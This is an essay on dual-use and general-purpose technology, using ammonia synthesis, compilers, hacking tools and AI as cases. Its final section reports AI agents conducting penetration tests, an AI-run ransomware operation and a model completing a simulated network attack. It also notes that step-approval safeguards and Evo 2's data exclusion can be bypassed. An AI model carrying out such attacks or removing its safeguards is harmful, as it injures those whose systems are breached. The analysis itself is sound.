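# The dual use of general-purpose technology: why progress in widely useful tools also helps people who do harm

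## What do "dual use" and "general-purpose technology" mean?

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Programmers use compilers to build software that keeps a hospital's patient records or checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. Criminals use the same compilers, many of them free to download, to build software that locks those records until the hospital pays. When a compiler is improved to produce faster programs or catch mistakes earlier, both groups benefit, even if the people who improved it didn't want to help criminals.

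Ethicists and officials say that such a tool has dual use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. The idea is ancient. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), a collection of essays, opens with lines from Plato's *Republic* in which the person best able to guard against disease is also best able to produce it unnoticed. The modern debate is about progress as well as individual tools. If better tools help whoever picks them up, then a society that gets better at computing, chemistry and biology is also equipping harmful actors, meaning the people, groups or states that would use a tool to injure others without justification. Some conclude that makers and governments should practise restraint, which means refusing to develop, publish or release something, or delaying or limiting it. Others think that such restraint sacrifices a great deal and prevents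 very little harm.

### From export licences to virus research

The older sense of "dual use" contrasts civilian use with military use. It grew out of the Cold War, when Western governments had to decide what their companies could sell to Communist countries. The term dates back to at least 1979, when the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade*, a study for the US Congress, included a heading on the military risk in "the proposed sale of a dual-use technology". The strategic dilemma there was that trade might make for peaceful relations but would also strengthen a possible enemy's economy and armed forces. Some recent papers give the term a later origin. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, looked for its earliest appearance and found one from 1993, and Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics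 innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, also date it to the 1990s.

American officials used the concept of dual use both to keep advanced technology from hostile states and to get their own military to use more civilian technology, as Reppy explains in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*. From the early 1980s, the Pentagon funded research with both commercial and military applications, according to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology. European law keeps the old sense of the term. The EU's 2021 export regulation applies to items, including software, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes" (quoted in Hähnel 2024, *Conceptualizing dual use*).

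The sense of "dual use" that contrasts good uses with harmful ones took hold after 2001. That year, Australian researchers looking for a new way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals, and critics feared that someone might do the same with smallpox. That autumn, someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States. In 2004 the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial biological research that others could misuse, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) recount in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how concern shifted from the spread of technologies and materials, which earlier policy had tried to stop, to the research itself, because strangers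 might misuse a scientist's work.

That left a very large field to watch, so American biosecurity advisers called a smaller part of it "dual use research of concern". *The Limits of Dual Use* (Mahfoud and colleagues, 2018) gives the US National Institutes of Health's definition. It covers life sciences research only if it is reasonable to expect that someone could directly misapply the results to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to health, crops, the environment or national security. Michael Selgelid writes in his introduction to Rappert and Selgelid's volume that almost any knowledge can serve good and bad purposes, and that "of concern" is for cases where malevolent use could be catastrophic.

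### Why "military" does not mean "bad"

Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) calls it far too simple to treat the civilian use as good and the military use as bad, a mistake that is easy to make because these senses share a name. An ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, replying to Mahfoud and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* (2018), gives the counterexample of drugs for post-traumatic stress, which help a soldier whether or not the soldier takes them in a war zone. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a quantum brain scanner that checks service personnel for damage from explosions. The gang that locks a hospital's files is an example of harmful civilian use.

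Even smallpox does not fit neatly into the military category. The Pennsylvania ethicist notes that highly lethal biological weapons are very hard to control after release, which makes them unattractive to an army, though this might not deter an apocalyptic cult.

The philosopher John Forge comes closest to defending the view that military use is bad use. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, Forge (2009) counts every new weapon as a bad use, including those that friendly states develop for their own defence, though he acknowledges that this short paper assumes the point. Even if he is right, armies could still have good uses for civilian technology that is not a weapon, such as a brain scanner. If he is wrong, some weapons are justified too. Either way, the moral question is what someone does with the tool, to whom and why, and knowing whether the user is a soldier is not enough to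 answer it. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens conclude that "dual use" works as a description and as a category for regulators, but is not enough by itself to determine whether a use is right.

### The kitchen-knife objection

Without the military test, "dual use" can become too broad to be useful. Kitchen knives are used in many stabbings, yet nobody regards cutlery as a problem for research ethics, and it would be strange to blame the manufacturer for a murder. The same is true of scissors, nails, batteries and mobile phones. If the term covers anything that somebody could use to do harm, it covers nearly everything people make, and it doesn't help scientists or officials decide where to look. Forge accepts that a category based on the mere possibility of bad use would be unmanageably large.

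Writers have tried to narrow the category in several ways, most obviously by the scale of harm. A knife injures a few people at a time, while a new pathogen might kill millions. *Dual-use decision making* reports a crude measure by the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, who multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten thousand deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. The numbers to multiply are hard to find, and someone must still decide how large the product has to be before a piece of research is worth a committee's time.

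Definitions also limit dual use to misuse that can be foreseen. The health institutes' definition requires that one can "reasonably" anticipate the misuse, but sets no threshold for what is reasonable. Forge wants evidence that actual people have both the capacity and the will to put the thing to bad use. This makes dual use depend on time and place. He gives the example of scissors, which have dual use between the airport security screen and the baggage hall. The threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland was lower when he wrote than ten years before, and he assumes that Iceland had no such threat, so the same materials could be dual use in one country and not in the other.

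Forge's definition of dual use covers an item only if weapons were not its intended or primary purpose. It also requires either a high enough risk that someone will use the item to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. The definition therefore excludes purpose-built weapons and stocks of anthrax. Forge thinks anthrax stocks need guards and locks but have no good use of their own that could create a dilemma.

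These limits help only partly. In 2015, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall judged that the dual-use label had not clearly identified which research needed extra scrutiny. Forge's phrases "sufficiently high" and "sufficiently great" also leave that decision open.

Forge's definition also has a drawback that matters a good deal for compilers. Forge excludes objects that have many uses and are readily available, arguing that nobody can control their supply and so there is no point in classifying them. That is sensible advice for an official drawing up a list of restricted goods, but it is too hasty as ethics, because it excludes the most general tools before anyone has asked how much harm they enable. The argument about general progress needs the broad sense of "dual use", which includes even kitchen knives. Scale, foreseeability and the maker's role then become things to weigh in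 each case rather than requirements for calling something dual use.

### General-purpose technology

The other term comes from economics. In a 1995 article, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg asked why a few technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, seem to drive growth across whole economies. They gave such technologies three marks:

- **Wide use.** Many sectors take the technology up as an input. Electric motors run lifts, looms and dentists' drills.
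- **Continuing improvement.** The technology goes on getting better or cheaper long after its first appearance.
- **New inventions built on it.** Progress in the technology makes invention more rewarding in the industries that use it. Better chips made it worthwhile to design digital hearing aids, and the sale of such products in turn pays for better chips.

The definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't involve harm, but the two terms overlap because a technology with thousands of uses will almost certainly have some bad ones. Dual-use research doesn't have to involve a general-purpose technology, though. The mousepox study was dual use by any definition, yet it was extremely specialised.

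Generality also comes in degrees. Strictly speaking, the computer is the general-purpose technology, and a compiler is a tool within computing that shares its defining features. A cheaper way of making fertiliser is a less clear case, because farmers everywhere may depend on it but it has only a few kinds of use.

An image intensifier, the component in night-vision goggles that amplifies faint light, is a specific tool with a short list of uses, such as soldiering, firefighting and filming animals at night. A compiler is a general tool, with too many uses to list. Only a few states can produce the best intensifiers, and buyers abroad need a licence, so a government can know roughly who has them. But anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can get a compiler the same day without giving a name.

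Specific misuses are harder to foresee with general tools. Righetti and Boulanin, who write about robotics, observe that anyone can see how navigation software might guide a drone strike, whereas more fundamental work has many applications, some of them not yet clear. Forge draws a similar contrast in his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid's collection. Newton could not have known all the applications of universal gravitation, but physicists in 1939 and 1940 could see where research on the uranium nucleus might lead. A compiler's developers can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it, but they cannot foresee who will do so or how, which they would need to know to prevent it.

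Intensifiers and compilers differ most in how much legitimate use a restriction would prevent. A government that refuses an export licence for an intensifier affects the buyer and perhaps a wildlife film crew, whereas withdrawing compilers would stop the production of nearly all software, including the hospital's. The withdrawal would also come too late. Forge distinguishes artefacts, which are physical objects, from the knowledge of how to make them. Officials who fail to control the supply of an object once can try again, but they cannot take back knowledge that has spread. For a tool that consists of code, restraint is therefore realistic mainly before the code is published.

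### The argument step by step

The case for restraint bears on what Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls the dual-use problem, which is the choice whether to pursue work that is likely to create or spread knowledge that others might misuse. The case also applies to tools of every kind.

1. Progress in a general-purpose technology makes its users better at many tasks, whatever their aims.
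2. Harmful actors are among those users, and makers cannot shut them out while serving everyone else.
3. So general progress makes harmful actors more capable.
4. More capable harmful actors do more harm, even after allowing for the help that the same progress gives to their victims and the police.
5. If makers, scientists or governments hold a technology back, harmful actors will not get the same capability in some other way.
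6. For at least some general-purpose technologies, the harm that restraint prevents would matter more than the benefits it gives up.
7. Therefore restraint would work: there would be less harm. (From 3, 4 and 5.)
8. Therefore, for those technologies, restraint is justified. (From 6 and 7.)

Step 3 is a modest claim and gives little reason for alarm. Burglars and locksmiths can both become more skilled while burglary declines, so the argument needs step 4 as a separate premise. Step 2 is weaker than it looks for some products, because a company that runs its software on its own machines can refuse a customer, which the developers of a free compiler can't do.

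Step 5 depends on the assumptions that nobody else would soon produce the same advance and that harmful actors would not switch to a different tool or target. If either assumption is false, step 7 fails.

Either of the two conclusions can also be true without the other. Withdrawing compilers would surely reduce the amount of malicious software in the world, but it would still be a terrible idea, so restraint can work without being justified. It can also be justified when it has no effect, though the numbered argument excludes this possibility. A chemist may refuse to work on a poison knowing that a colleague will finish the job within the month. The refusal prevents nothing, but many people would think it right. If they are correct, some restraint has a justification that does not depend on results.

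## Why do the harmful uses come with the good ones?

The case for restraint starts from the claim that general progress makes people better at many tasks, whatever their aims. Someone who learns to improve a system often learns how to damage it too. Progress also makes many goals, including bad ones, cheaper and easier to reach. And knowledge and tools spread well beyond the people their makers had in mind.

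### Control works in both directions

To keep patients safe, an anaesthetist studies how strongly a drug acts on the body, and a poisoner could use the same knowledge. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) makes this point about biology in *Which Future?*. Gene therapies often use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so researchers want to control how well a virus evades the immune system, how far it spreads and how often it has lethal side effects. Nielsen's rule of thumb is that people who can adjust such properties for the better can very often adjust them for the worse.

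It is only a rule of thumb. An optician who can correct short sight could just as easily make glasses that blur everything, but anyone wearing them could take them off. Control is dangerous only if the bad setting does serious damage that people cannot easily escape. Nielsen also accepts that the image of a two-way dial doesn't directly fit nuclear weapons. They depend on a chain reaction, which is a new kind of event and not a larger or smaller amount of something useful.

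### Progress lowers the cost of many goals

The philosopher David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, treats an invention as anything that reduces what it takes to reach some goal, including money, time, effort and emotional strain. The internet made it less painful to move far from one's family, because it is easier to keep in touch, and also less painful to insult strangers.

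Morrow's main example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show takes her nine hours, including travel, while a local amateur production takes three. If a new train cuts the journey to one hour each way, Broadway takes five hours, and Iris may start going there instead. Her tastes haven't changed, but Broadway now takes less time relative to the local production.

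General-purpose tools also reduce the skill a task requires. Before compilers, programmers had to write in something close to the machine's own instructions, which few people could do well. Compilers let far more people write software, including some who wanted to write malicious software. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything to have a similar effect on the most dangerous projects, which today take considerable expertise and resources.

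Making harm easier can help people who already intend it, and it can also tempt people who don't. Morrow suggests extending the model to people with a real but limited aversion to acting unethically, who might give way once wrongdoing becomes easy enough. But temptation depends on how much easier wrongdoing becomes relative to honest work, as it did for Iris. A better compiler makes honest programming more productive too, so it may give a wavering programmer no new reason to turn to crime. A tool that mostly made fraud easier would tempt them more. General progress is therefore more certain to help existing criminals than to create new ones.

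### Knowledge and tools spread

People can find new uses for a technology after its designer has decided what it is for. Morrow notes that Italian forces were using aeroplanes to kill people in their war with the Ottoman Empire less than a decade after the Wright brothers' first flight. Heyndels (2023) writes in *Technology and Neutrality* that most accounts deny Alfred Nobel intended dynamite for killing, but people have used it that way ever since. According to Peterson and Spahn (2010) in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, the telephone began as a device for people who were hard of hearing.

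Military tools can also spread to peaceful uses. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who points out that GPS began as an aid to launching nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Technologies spread at very different speeds, though. Someone has to build each new aeroplane, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing.

### Is all deep understanding dual use?

Nielsen makes the much stronger claim that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". He argues that understanding has no values built into it. A biologist who works out why some process in a cell is efficient has learned a fact, and good and bad applications both come later.

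Nielsen's historical example is quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms. Physicists developed it in the early twentieth century, and it contributed to semiconductors, materials science and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. In 2025 Nielsen wrote that "you couldn't get those benefits without the negative consequences". In the 2026 essay he is a little more cautious, writing only that it is hard to see how one could. He asks whether humanity should have given up quantum mechanics to avoid the bomb, and says that some people may answer yes but that this is far from a universal view.

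The example is a good one, because nobody in 1925 could have sorted the equations into those that would lead to transistors and those that would lead to bombs. But one example can't show that all deep understanding is like this. Astronomers know a good deal about how galaxies form, and nobody can use that knowledge to hurt anyone, because nobody can move a galaxy. Nielsen could reply that this understanding is not yet deep enough, or that its harmful use has not yet turned up. But if he can always reply this way, no example could ever count against his claim.

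A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Nielsen writes that deeper understanding expands our control of matter, and that good and bad uses have so far been thoroughly mixed wherever the understanding was broad and fundamental. This is a plausible generalisation from history. It doesn't cover the study of galaxies, or highly specialised findings that may have only one sort of use.

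Even the narrow version of Nielsen's claim does not establish the proportion of good uses to harmful ones. A theory is dual use whether it has a thousand good applications and one bad one or the reverse. Nielsen treats whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm as an empirical question that logic cannot settle. His claim helps to explain why harmful uses keep appearing, but it gives no reason to think that they outweigh the good ones.

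### Inseparable knowledge, separable tools

People have to build each application of quantum mechanics separately, even if Nielsen is right that the knowledge comes as a package. A factory that makes computer chips can't make a nuclear bomb. Universities all over the world teach quantum mechanics, yet fewer than ten states have nuclear weapons.

Ideas for weapons have spread further than the weapons. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark in a book, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the uranium or plutonium is so hard to get. Such material is a bottleneck, an input that a harmful project needs and few can supply. Governments can guard a bottleneck without suppressing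 knowledge of physics.

Separating the good tool from the bad one is harder when the tool consists mostly of information. Nielsen discusses Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained on genetic sequences from roughly 128,000 genomes. As a safety measure, the developers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people. This worked in the sense that the model does extremely badly when asked for viruses that infect humans.

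But Arc released both the model and its training code, so others can continue the training with the missing data. The developers warn in their paper that further training may get round the safeguard. Nielsen thinks this would almost certainly be quick and easy. He points out that gene therapy companies have a commercial reason to do it, because they need viruses that can infect human cells.

Arc made a tool with fewer dangerous uses than the science behind it, so a tool's good and harmful uses can be separable even when those of the underlying knowledge are not. But Arc could not guarantee that the tool would stay that way after giving it to everyone. Nobody could quickly turn a chip factory into a bomb factory, but someone with a copy of a model or a compiler can change what it does by editing it.

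### Are tools neutral?

Many people would say that tools are neutral and only their uses are good or bad, as in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people." The paper *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* rejects this view and points out that people often use it to defend free research, on the grounds that nobody needs to stop making discoveries if users are to blame for what happens.

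Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014) is the most explicit philosophical defence of the view that artefacts contain no moral values. In Heyndels' reconstruction, Pitt argues that artefacts could contain such values only if people could observe them there, and that people cannot. When Pitt looks at a bridge, he sees bricks and stones, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. For Pitt, a value is somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, and a bridge doesn't endorse anything.

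Heyndels replies that a list of physical properties does not fully describe a bridge. We can call a hammer bad only if we know what hammers are for. Historians and social scientists can investigate such purposes with ordinary evidence, and purposes can be cruel or kind. Heyndels' examples include city benches with spikes to stop homeless people from sleeping on them. This is a good answer to Pitt's demand for evidence. A defender of neutrality could still insist that the cruelty belongs to the people who ordered the spikes, but the spikes would have the same effect on homeless people.

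*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the best-known case against the view that technology is neutral. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, had about two hundred low bridges built over the parkways on Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Drawing on a biography of Moses, Winner says the bridges were deliberately built low and kept poor and Black people, who usually travelled by bus, away from a popular public beach. Heyndels notes that other scholars have disputed the story.

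Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester doesn't depend on anyone intending harm, and he knew of no one who had alleged a plot. The machines cost more than $50,000 each and made sense only for large farms. After their introduction in California, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

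Winner thinks that such technologies are flexible, because a different design or setting could have led to different results. Others leave much less choice. He argues that an atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government, because it is too dangerous to handle any other way. Some technologies fall in between, and suit a social arrangement without requiring it. Many advocates of solar power said that solar panels suited democracy in this way, though Winner himself thought the outcome would depend on the particular equipment and institutions.

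In *Technology and History* (1986), the historian Melvin Kranzberg stated his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." Eric Schatzberg, in his part of Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), complains that Kranzberg's explanation hardly makes the law clear, but Kranzberg's example of the insecticide DDT helps. Western countries banned DDT because it damaged wildlife and they could afford alternatives, while India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cites, DDT helped cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000 during the 1950s and 1960s. The same chemical had very different results in different places, and the users' good or bad intentions did not cause the difference.

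### The neutrality that the argument needs

Winner writes mainly about power, and Kranzberg about context and side effects, rather than misuse. The argument for restraint is compatible with both views. It requires tools to be neutral only in the sense that they work for people with bad aims as well as for people with good ones. Moses's parkways favoured people with cars over people who took the bus, but they were as useful to a bank robber with a car as to a doctor with one. Pitt could agree with this too, since the argument doesn't depend on whether the road contains any values.

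The argument also does not depend on the stronger thesis that Morrow attacks, which holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or act in ignorance. Morrow's counterexample is industrial fishing. Each crew does better by catching more, and together they destroy the stock they all live on, although none of them wishes anyone ill. If Morrow is right, anyone who counts only deliberate misuse will underestimate the harm that progress can do. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess the debate between Pitt and Morrow.

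The argument should not assume that tools are neutral in the sense of helping every aim equally. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are much more biased toward killing than pillows are, although people have committed murder with both. If tools favour some uses over others, their designers have some influence over what happens.

### What design can change

Winner distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features. For example, electronic sorters were added to the tomato harvester after its basic design was established, and they changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in California farming. Morrow imagines an online service with information about political candidates. Well-funded interest groups will use it even if it takes hours to understand. Ordinary voters have too little time for that, but some will use an easier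 version with the same information.

In Morrow's terms, design changes the relative costs of different uses. A pistol that fires only when it recognises its owner's fingerprint is much less useful to a thief. But the lock can't detect intentions, so the pistol still works for an owner who wants to shoot a burglar in self-defence or commit murder. A determined thief may also find a way to remove the lock, so such features do most to stop people who won't go to much trouble.

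Winner argues that designers have by far the most freedom when a technology is new, before investment and habit have fixed its form. Even then, they can't remove a harmful use that relies on the same functions as a good one. For example, a backup program reads a hospital's files, encrypts them and sends copies elsewhere, and malicious software can do the same to those files. The difference is whether the hospital agreed to it, which a compiler can't detect from the code.

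## What happened in food production, computing and biology?

A good use and a harmful one can depend on the same substance. Early in the twentieth century, farmers and munitions makers both needed nitrogen in a chemically usable form. Air is more than 78% nitrogen, but most crops can't use nitrogen gas. Much of the world's usable supply came from saltpetre, a natural nitrate mined in the deserts of northern Chile. German chemists then found an economical way to make nitrogen compounds from air, and the first factory was supplying the army as well as farms within two years of opening.

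Programming tools and cheap DNA have also helped both well-meaning users and people who do harm. The three histories differ in how well people foresaw the harmful uses and how far anyone could separate those uses from the good ones.

### Ammonia for farms and armies

Fritz Haber worked out how to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which manufacturers can turn into fertiliser. Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, scaled up Haber's laboratory apparatus, which was less than a metre high, into a factory that opened at Oppau in September 1913. That year the Haber-Bosch process still supplied only 4,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany consumed, while Chilean saltpetre supplied 116,000, according to Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*.

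The First World War changed that when the British navy cut Germany off from Chile in December 1914. Explosives makers needed nitric acid, which they had made mainly from Chilean saltpetre. The German government agreed to subsidise BASF's expansion with six million marks, and in May 1915 the company began turning its ammonia into concentrated nitric acid. The Oppau works made about 20 tons of ammonia a day when it opened. By the end of the war, Oppau and a new works at Leuna were together making 650 tons a day.

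Farmers later gained from this expansion too. Soon after the war, by one estimate, Germany could make 500,000 tons of nitrogen products a year for fertiliser, 60% of them by the Haber-Bosch process. It had built much of that capacity because the army needed explosives.

It is harder to say how much the Haber-Bosch process mattered to the war, because Germany also got synthetic nitrogen from cyanamide, a compound made by a different process. *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014) reports the view that a shortage of munitions would have cost Germany the war by 1915 if it had been unable to make synthetic nitrogen. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Germany needed Haber-Bosch in particular. When the war began, the largest German producer of concentrated nitric acid was Hoechst, which relied increasingly on cyanamide. Even in 1918 Hoechst made 375 tons of acid a day and BASF 140, although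 some of Hoechst's ammonia came from BASF's plant at Oppau. German cyanamide production grew more than twentyfold during the war. Without Haber's discovery, the government would presumably have built even more cyanamide works, which used a great deal of electricity.

The Allies fought the same war with natural nitrate. According to Bastias Saavedra, British production of powder and explosives rose from 50,000 tons in 1914 to more than 1,860,000 in 1917. Before the war, about a fifth of Chile's nitrate exports went into powder and explosives, and during it almost four-fifths had military uses. The old source of nitrogen was therefore as dual use as the new one, but the new one allowed a country under blockade to go on fighting.

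Chemists had foreseen this. Wilhelm Ostwald, who developed a way to turn ammonia into nitric acid, wrote in a newspaper in 1903 that "without saltpetre the best military is almost helpless". He added that a country able to block exports from Chile's few harbours could leave its opponent almost incapable of fighting. The inventor Ernest Kilburn Scott made similar statements in Britain in 1911 and 1912. Senior German officers had apparently given it less thought, since in 1914 Bosch had to explain to representatives of the War Ministry why explosives production depended on imports from Chile.

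Haber's own motives were mixed. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) notes that his Nobel lecture presented the work as a response to the growing demand for food. The lecture did not mention a further aim, which was to provide raw material for explosives. Haber was a German patriot and would not have called making explosives a misuse of his work. Whether it was depends on whether Germany was justified in fighting.

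BASF could not have made ammonia that was useful for growing wheat but useless for making explosives, though it could in principle have chosen its customers. Governments have since restricted who may buy some fertilisers, but in 1915 the government was the buyer that wanted explosives.

### How many people did the process feed, and how many did it kill?

Erisman and colleagues made the best-known attempt to quantify both the benefits and the harms of the Haber-Bosch process. They credit fertiliser made with it with feeding 48% of the world's population in 2008 and making possible around four billion births since 1908, or 42% of the total. They also link the process to between 100 million and 150 million deaths in armed conflicts during the twentieth century. The estimates of benefit and harm are both huge, but the researchers arrived at them in very different ways.

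The food estimate compares the actual population with the number of people farms could have supported without the extra nitrogen. It assumes that other improvements would still have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. If better seeds and irrigation would have raised it by more, fewer people owe their food to the process than estimated.

Other estimates are similar. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) puts the usual range at 40 to 50% of the population. Its chart uses Erisman's figures, so it isn't independent confirmation. However, the geographer Vaclav Smil had already estimated about 40% for the end of the twentieth century. Our World in Data holds the share constant at 48% after 2008 in its data series. It cites Rosa and Gabrielli, who estimated in 2023 that synthetic nitrogen fed about 3.8 billion people in 2019, roughly half the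 world.

It is therefore reasonable to say that about half of humanity now depends on synthetic nitrogen. Without Haber, many of these people would never have been born, rather than starved, and philosophers disagree about whether making a life possible is the same kind of benefit as saving one. People also need the fertiliser to different degrees. Europeans and North Americans use a lot of it to grow animal feed, and could eat adequately with less.

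It is also uncertain whether farmers could have found their nitrogen elsewhere. Our World in Data considers two substitutes and rejects both. Peas and beans add nitrogen to the soil, but in late nineteenth-century western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as staple cereals. Manure was scarce because farmers could feed few animals, and it is more plentiful today largely because synthetic fertiliser helps to grow the animals' feed. This argument is persuasive for farming with no synthetic nitrogen at all, but by 1914 factories were already making 120,000 tons a year of cyanamide, another synthetic source of nitrogen, which farmers spread directly on their fields. Some of the nitrogen that Haber-Bosch supplied would probably have reached farms anyway, at a higher price. The food estimates are therefore a better measure of dependence on the process than of the difference Haber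 made.

The evidence for the number of deaths is much weaker. Erisman and colleagues cite only Matthew White's online atlas of twentieth-century history for their range of 100 million to 150 million. White (2007), in *casualties of war*, counts 61 million deaths in the century's wars (42 million military and 19 million civilian) and another 83 million from genocide and tyranny. The total of 144 million is within Erisman's range, but it includes many people who did not die in armed conflict. Counting only the 61 million would leave out most civilians deliberately killed in wartime, because White lists them under genocide and tyranny.

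Other totals vary just as widely. The Polynational War Memorial, a website that records individual conflicts, gives a total of about 80 million, the sum of its best estimates. White's list also includes the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg's figure of 130 million to 142 million deaths in wars and conflicts. His monograph, *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century*, reaches about 231 million by counting everyone "killed or allowed to die by human decision", including victims of government-made famines and labour camps.

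Even if the total were settled, the main problem with Erisman's figure would remain: it makes no comparison with a world without Haber-Bosch. It counts people who died in conflicts, many of them from hunger, disease or blades. Explosives killed many of the others, but British output in 1917 shows how many explosives a country could make from natural nitrate. Blaming the process for a death requires showing that the person would otherwise have lived, and no one has shown this for 100 million people or any other number.

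The total also includes deaths from uses of explosives that most people think were justified, such as the deaths of German soldiers while Allied armies were defeating Hitler. So even a perfect count of deaths from Haber-Bosch explosives would not measure deaths from misuse.

Erisman and colleagues question how beneficial the Haber-Bosch process has been on balance, partly because it causes harm even when nobody misuses it. Farmers used about 100 million tonnes of Haber-Bosch nitrogen in 2005, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in their food. Much of the rest escaped into air and water, where it feeds algal blooms and reduces the variety of wild plants. They think Haber could not have foreseen these effects. The military use of his process was easier to predict.

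### Programming languages and shared code

Writing programs gradually became less work for everyone, including harmful actors, and no comparable event marks the point when computing became useful to them. In 1957 John Backus and colleagues at IBM described Fortran, one of the first widely used high-level languages. It let people write formulas in something like ordinary algebra, which a compiler then translated into machine instructions. They reported that one programmer took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions, which the programmer thought might have taken three days to write by hand.

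High-level programming languages first helped scientists and engineers, and now benefit nearly everyone who uses software. But they save the same labour whatever the program is for. In 2000 Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, wrote the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by email to millions of computers. He used a simple scripting language that Microsoft supplied with Windows so that people could automate routine tasks. Writing the worm in machine instructions would have taken far more skill.

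Programmers save even more labour by reusing code that others have written. A developer building an online shop will normally use a free encryption library instead of writing their own, because that is quicker and usually safer. A criminal who wants to lock a hospital's files can use the same library. Malicious programmers also share code with one another. In 2016 the programmers who wrote Mirai, which took over badly protected cameras and routers, published its source code, and others soon adapted it for their own attacks.

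### Tools for breaking in

Security-testing tools are a more uncomfortable case, because they help defenders by attacking their systems. In penetration testing, a company hires someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) discusses two established tools. Nessus scans systems for known weaknesses, and Metasploit supplies ready-made ways to exploit them. Metasploit gave many more people access to working attacks, but its stock of attacks was limited and a person still had to choose the target.

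The people who released such tools have argued about misuse since the 1990s. Some favour publishing tools and weaknesses openly, because publicity forces companies to act. Software vendors generally prefer to be warned privately and given time to fix a problem before it is published. Happe and colleagues describe a similar debate about teaching, in which writers on the ethics of hacking courses concluded that defenders must learn how attacks work, but wanted safeguards such as supervision and codes of conduct. Governments have also tried export controls on intrusion software.

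Permission again separates the good use from the bad one. A security tester has a contract that an intruder lacks, but the contract isn't part of the tool. Happe and colleagues suggest that makers withhold a tool if it makes malicious use easier by significantly more than it helps defence. This test is sensible, but makers would have to estimate both effects before release, without having observed either.

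### AI that writes code

Most recently, labour has been reduced by large language models, AI systems that can write code from a description in ordinary English. Connected to other software, a model can act as an agent, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. By early 2025, according to Happe and colleagues, some experimental agents matched junior penetration testers. After a new generation of models appeared around November 2025, the success rate of one of these agents, Cochise, rose 16- to 25-fold.

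Defenders have taken up the technology. XBOW, a commercial testing agent, succeeds up to about 85% of the time on its maker's own benchmark, and Amazon began selling an autonomous penetration-testing service in March 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. Such findings can help developers repair their software but could also help attackers break in. Anthropic limited public access to the model.

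Attackers also use AI. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that harmful actors mostly used language models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, fixing bugs in malware and writing deceptive messages. They rarely used them for new kinds of attack. JadePuffer, in July 2026, was the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. Someone also used a freely available agent to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. These cases show that AI can now carry out an attack, but we can't tell from them how many attacks would have happened without it.

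Mythos Preview is the clearest example in computing of general progress producing a harmful capability. Anthropic specialised it for long coding tasks and did not train it specifically for cybersecurity, yet it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A model that is good at analysing how software works can also find its flaws. Programmers want that ability every day, and removing it would make the model worse at ordinary repairs.

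Some tools ask a person to approve each step before the agent takes it. This common safeguard helps well-meaning users prevent accidents, but it does little about misuse because, as Happe and colleagues point out, an attacker can simply approve each step.

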